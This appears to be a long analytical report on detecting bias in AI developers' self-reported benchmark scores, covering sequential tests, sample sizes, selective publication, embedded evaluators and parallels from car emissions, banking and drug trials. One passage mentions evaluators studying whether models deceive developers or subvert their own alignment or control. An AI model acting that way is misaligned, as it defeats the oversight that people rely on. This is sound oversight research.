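A single release after a change provides little information about whether it belongs with the others, so the starting probability that it does strongly affects the result. In a cancer trial, *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) compared starting probabilities of 90% and 50%, alongside an analysis that assumed every trial belonged to the pool and one that used the new data alone. Reporting all four analyses would also suit a disputed case about a developer. If they all indicate bias, nobody needs to settle whether the old releases are relevant.

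### Starting a new series

When the link between old and new methods is too weak, the analyst can end the series and start another, as European analysts of car emissions had to consider when the official test changed. This requires no assumption about how the methods compare, but the new estimate cannot use any of the earlier data. If a method lasts for only six releases and each gap has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the estimated current bias cannot fall below 1.2 points. A bias of less than about 3 points would probably go undetected within any one series.

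Evidence against "no bias" can keep accumulating across a change of method if both sides changed together. An analyst can report a separate average gap for each method and still multiply the e-values from all of them. For example, if four series each end with an e-value of 2.2, the product is about 23, which is above the alarm level even though no single series is convincing. The analyst could then conclude that the developer's reports have been biased at some point, but would have only a rough idea of the size of the bias under each method.

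If only one side changed, the e-values from after the change are valid only when the new methods match. An analyst who isn't sure they match should leave those e-values out until a rerun or a bridge has estimated the offset.

### When the results prompt the change

All these repairs become less reliable if the developer changed its method because of the results. The change is then evidence about a result that nobody outside the developer has seen.

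Suppose a developer's measurements are unbiased, with a chance error of 3 points, and it knows roughly what score to expect. It publishes the result from its usual method unless that result is more than 3 points too low, in which case it switches to another method and publishes the new result. About 16% of releases involve a switch. The releases without a switch have an average gap of +0.9, even though the measurements are unbiased, because the developer has discarded the results that were much too low. The releases with a switch have an average gap of zero, and the overall average is +0.7.

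An analyst might exclude the releases that changed method because they aren't comparable with the rest. Here that would raise the average from +0.7 to +0.9, since the excluded releases are the only ones without a bias. The results that the developer discarded would have averaged −4.6, and including them would bring the average for the usual method back to zero. Selective publication is a form of reporting bias, so an analyst would be right to raise an alarm. But one who ignored the reason for the changes would probably blame generous measurement and look for a nonexistent fault in the grading.

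Changing benchmarks can also make a biased developer look accurate. If outside bodies find a large gap on one benchmark, the developer can switch to another that nobody else runs. There will then be no new gaps to pool, however much the developer exaggerates. The e-values collected so far remain valid, but the combined evidence stops growing.

OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified shows how hard such changes are to interpret. The company examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Problems whose tests accepted bad solutions would seldom have been in that sample, because o3 would have appeared to solve them. The search was therefore much more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. The best reported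 score on the benchmark had also risen by only 6 points in six months, so developers had less progress to advertise on it.

But OpenAI also acted on evidence that its results were too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and the model's reasoning on one included details it had apparently seen in training. OpenAI then dropped the whole benchmark instead of removing only the problems that o3 had failed. The results clearly prompted the change, but that isn't good evidence that OpenAI wanted to hide a weak score.

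A pattern over several changes would be more informative. An analyst could rank a developer's benchmarks by how well its model did against competitors, and see which ones the developer dropped from its next report. If it dropped four out of 12 without regard to the results, the chance that all four would be among its six worst is 15 in 495, or 3%. An innocent developer usually has good reasons to drop a test on which models already score close to 100%, and such tests would rarely be among its worst results. It might still drop a flawed test that happened to put its model at an unfair disadvantage, so the analyst would need to read the stated reasons too.

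Zhu's study suggests that the changes developers announce may not be typical. The developers' accounts failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment but only 52% of those that strengthened one. The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Zhu doesn't infer an intention to conceal, because the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe what they have added. Either way, an analyst who allowed only for announced changes would miss a larger share of the unfavourable ones. The study covers safety commitments rather than test scores, though, and nobody seems to have counted unannounced changes in how developers run their benchmarks.

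A developer can avoid suspicion by announcing a new method before testing the next model, and by publishing results from both methods for at least one release. Publishing both means the developer can't choose which result to report. It also gives outsiders a bridge model that the developer has tested with both methods, which they can't otherwise obtain.

If the developer does neither, an analyst can still show how much the missing results might matter. Suppose ten releases tested with the usual method have an average gap of +1.5, and the developer changed its method for two others. If the usual method would have given those two an average gap of −4.6, as in the example above, the average across all twelve would be +0.5. If their gaps would have been like the rest, it would stay at +1.5. An outside body can't recover the discarded scores by running the old method on those two models, because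 the bad luck in the developer's runs won't recur. But it can find out whether the models are weaker on the old test, which would suggest that the developer was avoiding a true result rather than an unlucky one.

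## How many releases and years does it take?

The number of releases and years needed to reach a conclusion depends on the size of the bias, the chance error in each gap and the real variation between releases. If the methods stay the same throughout, an analyst can calculate it before collecting any data.

### The number of releases

In a test that the analyst performs once, the average of *R* gaps has a standard error of √((*s*² + τ²)/*R*). A one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power if the true bias, *d*, is 2.49 of these standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for *R* gives

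*R* = 6.2(*s*² + τ²)/*d*²

Halving the bias therefore quadruples the number of releases.

The formula for Wald's sequential test comes from how fast the evidence grows. If the analyst has guessed the bias correctly, each release adds *d*²/(2(*s*² + τ²)) to the logarithm of the evidence on average. The alarm level is 20, so the total has to reach ln(20), or 3.0:

average wait = 2(*s*² + τ²)ln(20)/*d*²

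With a chance error of 3 points, the two formulas give these numbers of releases:

| True bias | Single test, τ = 0 | Sequential test, τ = 0 | Single test, τ = 4 | Sequential test, τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 56 | 54 | 155 | 150 |
| 2 points | 14 | 13 | 39 | 37 |
| 5 points | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

Both formulas slightly underestimate the number of releases needed. The single test needs another release or two if the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the gaps. The sequential formula doesn't account for how the evidence tends to jump past 20, so the true average for a 2-point bias with τ at zero is about 15 releases.

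The two tests look alike because the sequential formula's multiplier, 2 × ln(20) = 6.0, happens to be close to the single test's multiplier of 6.2 at 80% power. At 90% power, the single test's multiplier rises to 8.6, but the sequential formula's stays at 6.0 because it doesn't depend on power.

The number of releases a sequential test needs also varies widely around its average. The standard deviation is about 80% of the mean, whatever the noise or the bias. For a 1-point bias with τ at zero, a tenth of all series reach the alarm within about 18 releases and half within about 44, but another tenth take more than 110. Chance errors early on can end the test quickly or leave a deficit that later releases must make up, so an analyst can't promise when the test will reach the alarm.

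*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* gives a similar result for a test that doesn't need a guess about the bias. For one stream of data, Bharti and colleagues prove a bound on the wait that grows with ln(1/(α*d*²))/*d*², where α is the false-alarm limit and *d* is the bias on a scale from −1 to 1. The extra *d*² inside the logarithm is there because the test has to estimate the size of the bias along the way. Halving the bias therefore more than quadruples the bound.

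### From releases to years

A release is usable if the developer published a system card and an outside body measured the model on at least one of the tests reported in the card. Nobody seems to have counted the releases of 2025 or 2026 that meet both conditions.

The best substitute is the survey of 2025 announcements by Baack and colleagues, in which 112 of the 139 releases highlighted at least one benchmark, or about ten per developer. Some of those ten will have no outside result on the same test. The survey also counted versions such as Pro and Flash separately if the developer made separate claims about them, so the number of distinct models is lower still. However, system cards may report tests that the announcements omit. Outside bodies should be able to obtain most of the models easily, since 94 of the 139 were open-weight and another 10 were fully open-source. The other 35 were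 closed, and they include most of the models that regulators worry about.

Eight usable releases a year is therefore a working assumption, and probably a generous one for most developers. At that rate, and with no variation between releases, a single test of one developer takes:

- seven years to detect a 1-point bias
- 21 months to detect a 2-point bias
- less than five months to detect a 5-point bias

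With τ at 4 points, these waits grow to 19 years, 5 years, and 10 or 11 months. Five developers with the same 1-point bias would together supply the 56 releases in about 17 months instead of 7 years.

### Variants of one model

Developers often build several products on one base model, such as a fast version and one that reasons for longer. Counting each as a separate release overstates how quickly independent data accumulate. The same team usually tests all the variants with the same prompts, scaffold and grader, so if those choices are generous, the gap rises for every variant. An outside evaluator's mistake can also affect the whole family, for example if its software misreads the models' answer format.

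If the variation between releases comes from the base models, all variants of one model share it, and the average gap of *m* variants has a variance of τ² + *s*²/*m*. With *s* = 3 and τ = 4, one variant has a variance of 25. Averaging four variants reduces it to 18.25, whereas averaging four unrelated releases would reduce it to 6.25. The four variants give as much precision as 1.4 independent releases, and an unlimited number would give only as much as 1.6. To detect a 2-point bias, an analyst would need 29 base models with four variants each, or 39 with one each.

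Ignoring the dependence also causes false alarms. An analyst with 16 gaps from four base models would calculate a standard error of 1.25 points, when the true figure is 2.1. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would then wrongly flag about 17% of honest developers. The simplest remedy is to average the variants' gaps for each base model before testing. If τ is zero and the chance errors are independent, averaging is unnecessary because the variants' gaps share only the bias.

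It isn't always clear whether two models are different enough to count as separate releases. In a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR mentions its own time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 appears from its name to be an update of Opus 4, but an outsider can't tell how much of the model, or of Anthropic's testing, changed between them. A cautious analyst would count those two as one release.

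### What shortens the wait most

There are several ways to get an answer sooner. The table starts from a developer with a 2-point bias, one test per release, a chance error of 3 points and a variation of 4, and makes one change at a time:

| Change | Chance error | Variation | Releases needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4 | 39 | 4.9 years |
| Both sides use the same questions | 2.1 | 4 | 32 | 4.0 years |
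| Four tests per release | 1.5 | 4 | 29 | 3.6 years |
| Fixed methods halve the variation | 3.0 | 2 | 21 | 2.6 years |
| Five developers with the same bias | 3.0 | 4 | 39 | 1 year |
| Same questions, four tests and fixed methods | 1.1 | 2 | 8 | 1 year |

Adding developers is the most effective single change, but only if they share the bias. If just one of the five has it, a test of the average would take almost nine years even without any variation between releases.

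Among changes that involve only one developer, the best one depends on whether *s* or τ is larger. In this example τ is larger, so adding questions can shorten the wait by at most 36%. If τ were zero, fixing the methods would not shorten the wait, but running four tests per release would cut the number of releases needed from 14 to 4 and the wait to six months. This saving requires the four tests to have independent chance errors and show the same bias. Four mathematics tests that a developer runs with one lenient grader would add less information than the table implies.

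The data conflict on which case is typical. Epoch AI's gaps on GPQA Diamond show no sign of variation beyond chance, whereas Donahue's, from many benchmarks, have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If one developer's gaps varied that widely, a 2-point bias would take 187 releases, or 23 years, to detect. Removing a chance error of 4 points would save only three of those years. On a mixed set of benchmarks, agreeing on methods would therefore probably help much more than asking more questions. None of these changes would reduce a shared offset.

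### A bias that doesn't last

All these waiting times are based on the assumption that the bias stays the same until someone detects it. That is plausible over a few months but much less so over seven years, because by then a developer will have replaced its tests and probably most of the team that runs them.

Suppose a developer reports with a 2-point bias for seven releases and then reports accurately for the next seven. The average bias over the 14 releases is 1 point, and the power of the single test falls from 80% to about 35%. If the developer kept alternating, the analyst would need 56 releases rather than 14 to get back to 80% power, and 28 of them would be biased.

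The sequential test has only about a 22% chance of raising the alarm during the first seven releases. After those seven, a typical series has evidence of about 4.7, and each accurate release multiplies it by about 0.8. Seven accurate releases therefore bring it back to 1, and the record looks neutral even though a customer who bought one of the first seven models relied on an inflated score. A test that allows for a bias starting late helps when accurate reports come first, but it can't do much about a bias that ends before the evidence has built up.

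Bharti and colleagues' bound doesn't cover this situation either, because it assumes independent results with a constant average. The bias may also shrink because a developer becomes more careful once outsiders start to publish gaps. In that case, the test loses power because reporting has improved.

If the bias instead rises steadily from zero to 4 points over 14 releases, the average is 2 and the single test keeps its 80% power. But the estimate of +2 is only half the bias in the newest model, which is the one customers are deciding whether to use.

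### Will embedded evaluators supply the numbers?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. By late November, both had begun to do so, on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

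OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that it will examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, and whether anyone would notice.
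- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception.

This falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that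 none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

The more important limitation for pooling is that most of this work will produce a reasoned judgement about risk, as METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports did, and an analyst can't subtract a judgement from a score. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic's February 2026 report doesn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey of model use that provides little evidence about the overall risk. This criticism is serious and arguably more useful than a 2-point gap on a mathematics test, but it can't serve as half of a matched pair. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's own August report, under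 terms that predate the new access.

An analyst could count such opinions by recording whether each review was harsher or milder than the developer's own conclusion. With the simple bet on signs that stakes 20% of the evidence each time, 17 harsher reviews in a row would reach the alarm level. At a few reviews a year, collecting them would take longer than detecting a 2-point bias from scores. The bet would also be unfair to the developer, because reviewers look for weaknesses and would probably be harsher than an honest developer more than half the time.

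Transluce comes closest to producing a number. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, with permission for Transluce to run some of its own tests on a handful of models. If OpenAI had published a released model's score on an alignment test and Transluce repeated that test, the two results would form a matched pair. But Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, and a six-week project covers at most one or two releases. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027. At Anthropic, the best prospect is a planned arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, which would include model evaluations.

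More access can also produce many measurements that aren't independent. METR may sample many checkpoints (saved copies of a model at different stages of training) from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning run. Because they all come from one run, they improve an estimate of a developer's reporting bias little more than a single release would.

### Who decides what gets published

A developer that controls publication can slow or distort the accumulation of evidence. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and that evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is at the lowest level, and METR is at the highest. Apollo Research's terms, which thezvi quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings merely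 because they are unfavourable.

The older route gave developers more control. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". If the public sees an outside result only in the developer's report, the developer has some say over both results in the pair.

Even a mild filter on which gaps get published could hide most of a developer's bias. Suppose the true bias is 2 points, each gap has a chance error of 3 points, and the developer withholds permission to publish any gap above +4. A quarter of the gaps would disappear, and the rest would average +0.7 instead of +2. There is no evidence that any developer does this, but an analyst can't rule it out from the published gaps. Evaluators who need approval should therefore at least announce in advance which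 tests they will run. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, which would reveal part of such a filter.

### One assessor for several developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a design better suited to pooling, although it had a different purpose. It assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

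If a similar exercise also reran one published test for each of the four companies, each round would yield four gaps measured by the same method. Detecting a 2-point bias shared by all four companies, with no variation between releases, would take 14 gaps, which means four rounds. That is four years if the exercise is annual and one year if it is quarterly. With four tests per company, one round would be enough. The evaluator would still need a released model and an already published score from each company, and one evaluator's mistakes could affect the results for all four companies at once.

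Access of this kind could also improve each measurement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code, evaluation data and conversations with the engineers responsible. With these, an evaluator could put the same questions to the model in the same way as the developer, which would reduce both *s* and τ. But evaluators may use the access to study broader and messier things. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford University warns that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds "a lot more sources of variance". If that doubled both the chance error and the variation between releases, the number of releases needed would quadruple.

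### The audits in Illinois

Audits required by law are the other new source of outside results. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, becoming the first American state to require annual audits. New York's version requires a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it (NPR Illinois, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

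The duty begins in 2028. Legislators first planned to start it in 2027, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* expects this to cover only a handful of developers.

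These audits will mostly yield opinions too. The auditor checks whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, and a company can comply fully while overstating its benchmark scores. TechNet, an industry group, complained during the debate that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. An auditor might rerun some dangerous-capability tests to check that the developer applied its thresholds correctly, but Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* notes that only a redacted summary will be published. The full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who would be better placed than the public to pool any numbers in them.

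Even if every yearly audit contained one matched pair, detecting a 2-point bias in one developer would take 14 audits, so a series that began in 2028 would end in 2041. Five developers with the same bias would supply 15 pairs in three rounds, by 2030 at the earliest. Four comparable tests per audit could shorten the wait for a single developer to four rounds, provided the methods didn't change and the bias was the same on every test.

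For the next few years, most usable numbers will therefore have to come from bodies that already run benchmarks on released models, such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and CAISI. They can start as soon as a model is available and don't need the developer's permission to publish. Embedded evaluators could speed up that work considerably by confirming which prompts, scaffolds and settings the developer used, even if they never published scores themselves.

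## How long did it take in other industries?

Outsiders have pooled discrepancies in companies' self-assessed results on car emissions, bank risk and drug trials. In each field, a firm finding took more than a decade, though chance error often wasn't the main obstacle. Usable data sometimes existed for years before anyone analysed them, as in the Bristol and Shipman cases.

### Car emissions

Car makers measure the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new models in a laboratory, and the European Union sets their targets in terms of these official figures. A low figure favours the manufacturer, so the gap here is real-world emissions minus official emissions, as a percentage of the official figure.

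The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organisation, first reported on this gap in 2012. It used 28,000 cars whose drivers had recorded their fuel use on Spritmonitor, a German website. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, extended the series to about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. They also published yearly averages for new cars in the EU, using Spritmonitor to estimate the real-world values. Dividing one average by the other gives the gap:

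| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Real-world CO2 (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
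| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

The gap grew by about 1 point a year until 2007, then by about 3 points a year until 2015. The EU adopted binding CO2 targets in 2009, so the faster growth roughly coincided with a stronger incentive to report low figures.

Chance error was tiny because Spritmonitor had about 10,000 cars for each year. If individual cars' gaps had a standard deviation of 15 points, each yearly average would have a standard error of 0.15 points. Even with a tenth as many cars, the rise since 2001 would have been clear by 2005, seven years before the ICCT's first report.

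The gap was harder to interpret, because real driving differs from a laboratory test and even a scrupulous manufacturer would probably have had one. Tietge and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the trend. Regulators had not amended the test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), since the 1990s, and the researchers assumed that any bias in who used the websites was constant, so neither could explain a fivefold increase.

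An analyst of AI releases could use the same approach, because subtracting early gaps from late ones removes any constant offset they share. But the result measures only the change in bias, and the method works only if the offset is in fact constant.

The timing of the increases also suggested that manufacturers were responsible. A model's gap tended to jump when a new generation went on sale and then level off, as one would expect if each new approval test gave engineers another chance to exploit the rules. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory procedure caused more than half of the gap. Another attributes more than a third to the driving resistances used in the test, which were lower when manufacturers supplied them than when independent bodies measured them. Some causes were more innocent, such as laboratories leaving the air conditioning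 off.

The gap varied widely between companies. In 2017, Honda and Mazda each had a gap of 24%, compared with an average of 37% for all manufacturers on Spritmonitor. Tietge and colleagues point out that the system penalised companies with realistic figures, because competitors with less realistic figures could meet the same targets more cheaply.

The outside measurements varied too. In 2017, the gap ranged from 29% to 48% depending on the source. When the Spanish website km77.com lowered its maximum test speed, the change reduced the average gap by 18 points for 20 cars it had tested both ways. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Mock and colleagues, 2017) put the average gap across all sources at 42% for 2016, and the next edition revised that figure to 40%. A 2-point revision would matter a great deal to an analyst looking for a bias of the same size.

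### A new emissions test

In September 2017, the EU began to replace the NEDC with a more realistic test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) found that cars built in 2018 had a gap of 32.7% under the old test and 7.7% under the new one. Joining the two series without an adjustment would make it look as if manufacturers had suddenly become much more accurate.

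The gap under the new test then grew to 14.1% by 2022. To compare this with the old series, Dornoff and colleagues used an official estimate that the new test gives values 1.21 times as high as the old one. On the old scale, cars built in 2022 had average official emissions of 118 g/km and real-world emissions of 162 g/km, a gap of 37%. By this measure, the gap had returned to near its previous peak within five years.

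That comparison applies one conversion factor to every model, like the constant corrections from bridge models, but the change of test may have affected manufacturers differently. Audi's gap, for instance, was consistently above average under the NEDC and below average under the WLTP.

Early results from the new test were also misleading. The ICCT's first estimate of the WLTP gap for 2018 was about 14%, based on 526 cars, but its later estimate was 7.7%, based on about 15,200. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a difference this large would be surprising unless the gaps for individual cars had a standard deviation of more than 70 percentage points. The first few hundred cars were probably unrepresentative. The first models that outsiders test after an AI benchmark changes could be unrepresentative too.

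### Fuel meters as a new reference

Since 2021, new combustion and hybrid cars in the EU have carried meters that record fuel consumption and distance. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed meter data from about 8 million cars. With plug-in hybrids excluded, the gap between official and real-world CO2 values rose from 18% for cars registered in 2021 to 19% for those registered in 2023.

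Drivers' own records on Spritmonitor gave a gap of only 11% to 12% for the same years, so switching to the better reference made the gap larger. Díaz and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, but suspect that Spritmonitor has too few company cars. Both sources showed the gap rising by about 1.5 points.

The meters aren't fully independent, since manufacturers collected all the data published so far and must demonstrate the meters' accuracy for approval. Coverage also fell from about 42% of cars registered in 2021 to 13% of those registered in 2023. For 2023, weighting the sample to match registrations lowered the gap by about 3 points, more than the gap had grown since 2021.

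Plug-in hybrids had a far larger gap, which rose from 265% to 401%. This was mainly because the official procedure assumed people would drive on electricity much more than they did. This is a fault in the test's assumptions, not evidence that manufacturers mismeasured their cars.

Regulators acted slowly. The new test arrived five years after the ICCT's first report, and the meters arrived after nine. According to the European Commission, national authorities must also check official values by testing cars already in use. Under its rules, the EU would adjust manufacturers' results for a growing gap only from 2030, 18 years after the first report. The EU corrected the assumption about plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. But according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026), a preliminary draft in the European Parliament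 would suspend future corrections.

### Banks' estimates of their trading losses

Large banks use their own models to estimate how much they could lose in a day's trading. This estimate, called value at risk, is usually the loss a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital, so banks have a reason to understate it.

In 1996, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced a check called a back-test. It counts the exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeded the bank's estimate, over 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions bring no penalty, five to nine normally raise the capital requirement, and ten or more lead supervisors to presume that the model is faulty. If exceptions are independent, the chance of reaching five is:

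| True rate of exceptions | Expected number in 250 days | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 2.5 | 11% |
| 2% | 5 | 56% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 87% |

A bank with twice as many exceptions as it claims would escape a penalty in 44% of years, and an accurate bank would be penalized in 11% of years. To reach 80% power with a 5% limit on false alarms, the test would need about 800 trading days, or more than three years. The power is low because the test uses only rare events, so a loss just below the estimate counts the same as a profit.

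Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, pooled the evidence differently. They found that banks had more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell, when understating risk would have been most useful. This was especially true of banks with large trading businesses. In their first draft (2014), they reported three times as many exceptions after a fall of one standard deviation in equity, but in the published abstract they wrote only "substantially more".

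Falling markets could produce the same pattern without any under-reporting, because they reduce banks' capital and cause unexpected losses at the same time. Begley and colleagues also found that the effect was largest when risk was high throughout the financial system, which fits either explanation. To separate the two, they used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. There is no reason for market conditions to change at the same point, so this is considerably stronger evidence that incentives matter.

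Someone analyzing AI releases could similarly test whether a developer's gaps are larger when it is under more competitive pressure. A shared offset would cancel if it were the same under both levels of pressure. But comparing two equal halves of a series takes four times as many releases as testing its average. With a chance error of 3 points per release and no other variation, detecting a 2-point difference between the halves would take about 56 releases, compared with 14 for a 2-point average.

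### Several banks, one borrower

Banks also estimate the probability that each borrower will default, and a lower estimate reduces the capital they need. A bank that reports lower probabilities than another may be too optimistic or may have safer customers.

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) separated these explanations by using syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. Suppose three banks put a risky company's probability of default at 4%, 5% and 6%, and a safe company's at 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%. The tenfold difference comes from the borrowers. The first bank's estimates are a fifth below the average for both companies, which can't be due to the borrowers because all three banks share them. If a borrower is hard to assess, the banks' estimates will vary, but that wouldn't explain why the same bank is lowest every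 time.

Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Plosser and Santos found differences of up to 1 percentage point in the probability of default across whole portfolios, which is large for loans that seldom default. The relationship remained after they accounted for each bank's usual optimism, so a permanently optimistic model can't explain it. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, adds that low-capital banks' estimates explained loan prices less well, which suggests they contained less information.

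Some disagreement is legitimate. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues connect it with differences in banks' credit models and private information as well as their incentives. The method also compares each bank only with the other lenders in the syndicate, so it would not detect the bias if they all understated the risk by the same amount.

The first draft of the trading study and the report on syndicated loans both appeared in 2014, 18 years after the back-test began. In December 2017, the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's internal models could not reduce its total risk-weighted assets, on which capital requirements are based, below 72.5% of the figure from standard formulas. Regulators already had other concerns about these models, some of them longstanding, so the studies were at most part of the reason for the limit. The limit reduces the benefit of under-reporting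 without requiring anyone to prove which banks do it.

### Industry-sponsored drug trials

Davidson (1986), in *Source of funding and outcome of clinical trials*, compared 107 published trials and found that those with drug company funding were more likely to favour the new treatment. Seventeen years later, Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003) pooled studies of this question in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* and found that the odds of an outcome favouring the sponsor were about four times as high in company-funded research.

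The most thorough review comes from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) included 75 papers, each comparing groups of drug or device studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable effectiveness results (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 1.4) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. For harms, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether sponsored studies were more or less likely to report favourable results.

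If half of independent studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored ones did. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 160 studies of each kind. A single company's trials of one drug would rarely be enough.

The cause remains in dispute. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did no worse on the usual measures of trial quality. Sponsored studies also more often had adequate blinding, and BRANDO linked a lack of adequate blinding to exaggerated benefits. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks don't explain. Bero, who also worked on the Cochrane review, argued in a 2013 editorial that reviewers should therefore count funding as a source of bias in its own right. The statistician Jonathan Sterne replied that funding is not itself a flaw in a trial, and that reviewers should look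 directly for the ways it could distort results, such as unpublished outcomes or a weak comparison treatment.

Company-funded trials could also succeed more often because companies choose promising drugs to test. The review can't rule this out, since it mostly compares sponsored trials of some treatments with independent trials of others. The association is well established, but its size is a poor guide to how much any particular sponsored result is exaggerated.

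Leading medical journals began to require advance registration of trials in 2005, mainly because companies had left unfavourable results unpublished. Registration lets outsiders see which trials and outcomes are missing, although it doesn't stop a sponsor from choosing a weak comparison.

### How AI releases differ

| Record | Observations | Stability of the test | Outside reference |
|---|---|---|---|
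| Car emissions | About 10,000 cars a year on one website | One test for about two decades, then another | Drivers' records, later fuel meters |
| Bank trading risk | About 250 days a year per bank | Largely the same back-test since 1996 | The bank's actual losses |
| Bank loan ratings | Several ratings of each loan | Each bank has its own model | Other lenders |
| Drug trials | 75 papers, each covering many studies | Designs differ between trials | Studies with other funding |
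| AI releases | Perhaps eight a year per developer | Half of highlighted benchmarks appear in at most two releases | Evaluators, often with a different setup |

The car data contain fewer independent claims by manufacturers than the number of cars suggests, because all the cars of one version share a single official figure. Extra drivers only make the real-world average more precise, much as extra questions do in an AI test. The bigger difference from AI is the size of the bias. Even the 7% gap of 2001 would correspond to 5.6 points on a benchmark score of 80%. Two releases could reveal a gap that large if the chance error were 3 points and nothing else varied. Car makers also had to publish results from a test that regulators chose, whereas AI developers can drop a benchmark whenever they like.

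The comparison with trading risk fails because a bank predicts its loss and soon learns whether the actual loss exceeded that estimate, while no later event reveals a model's true score on a benchmark.

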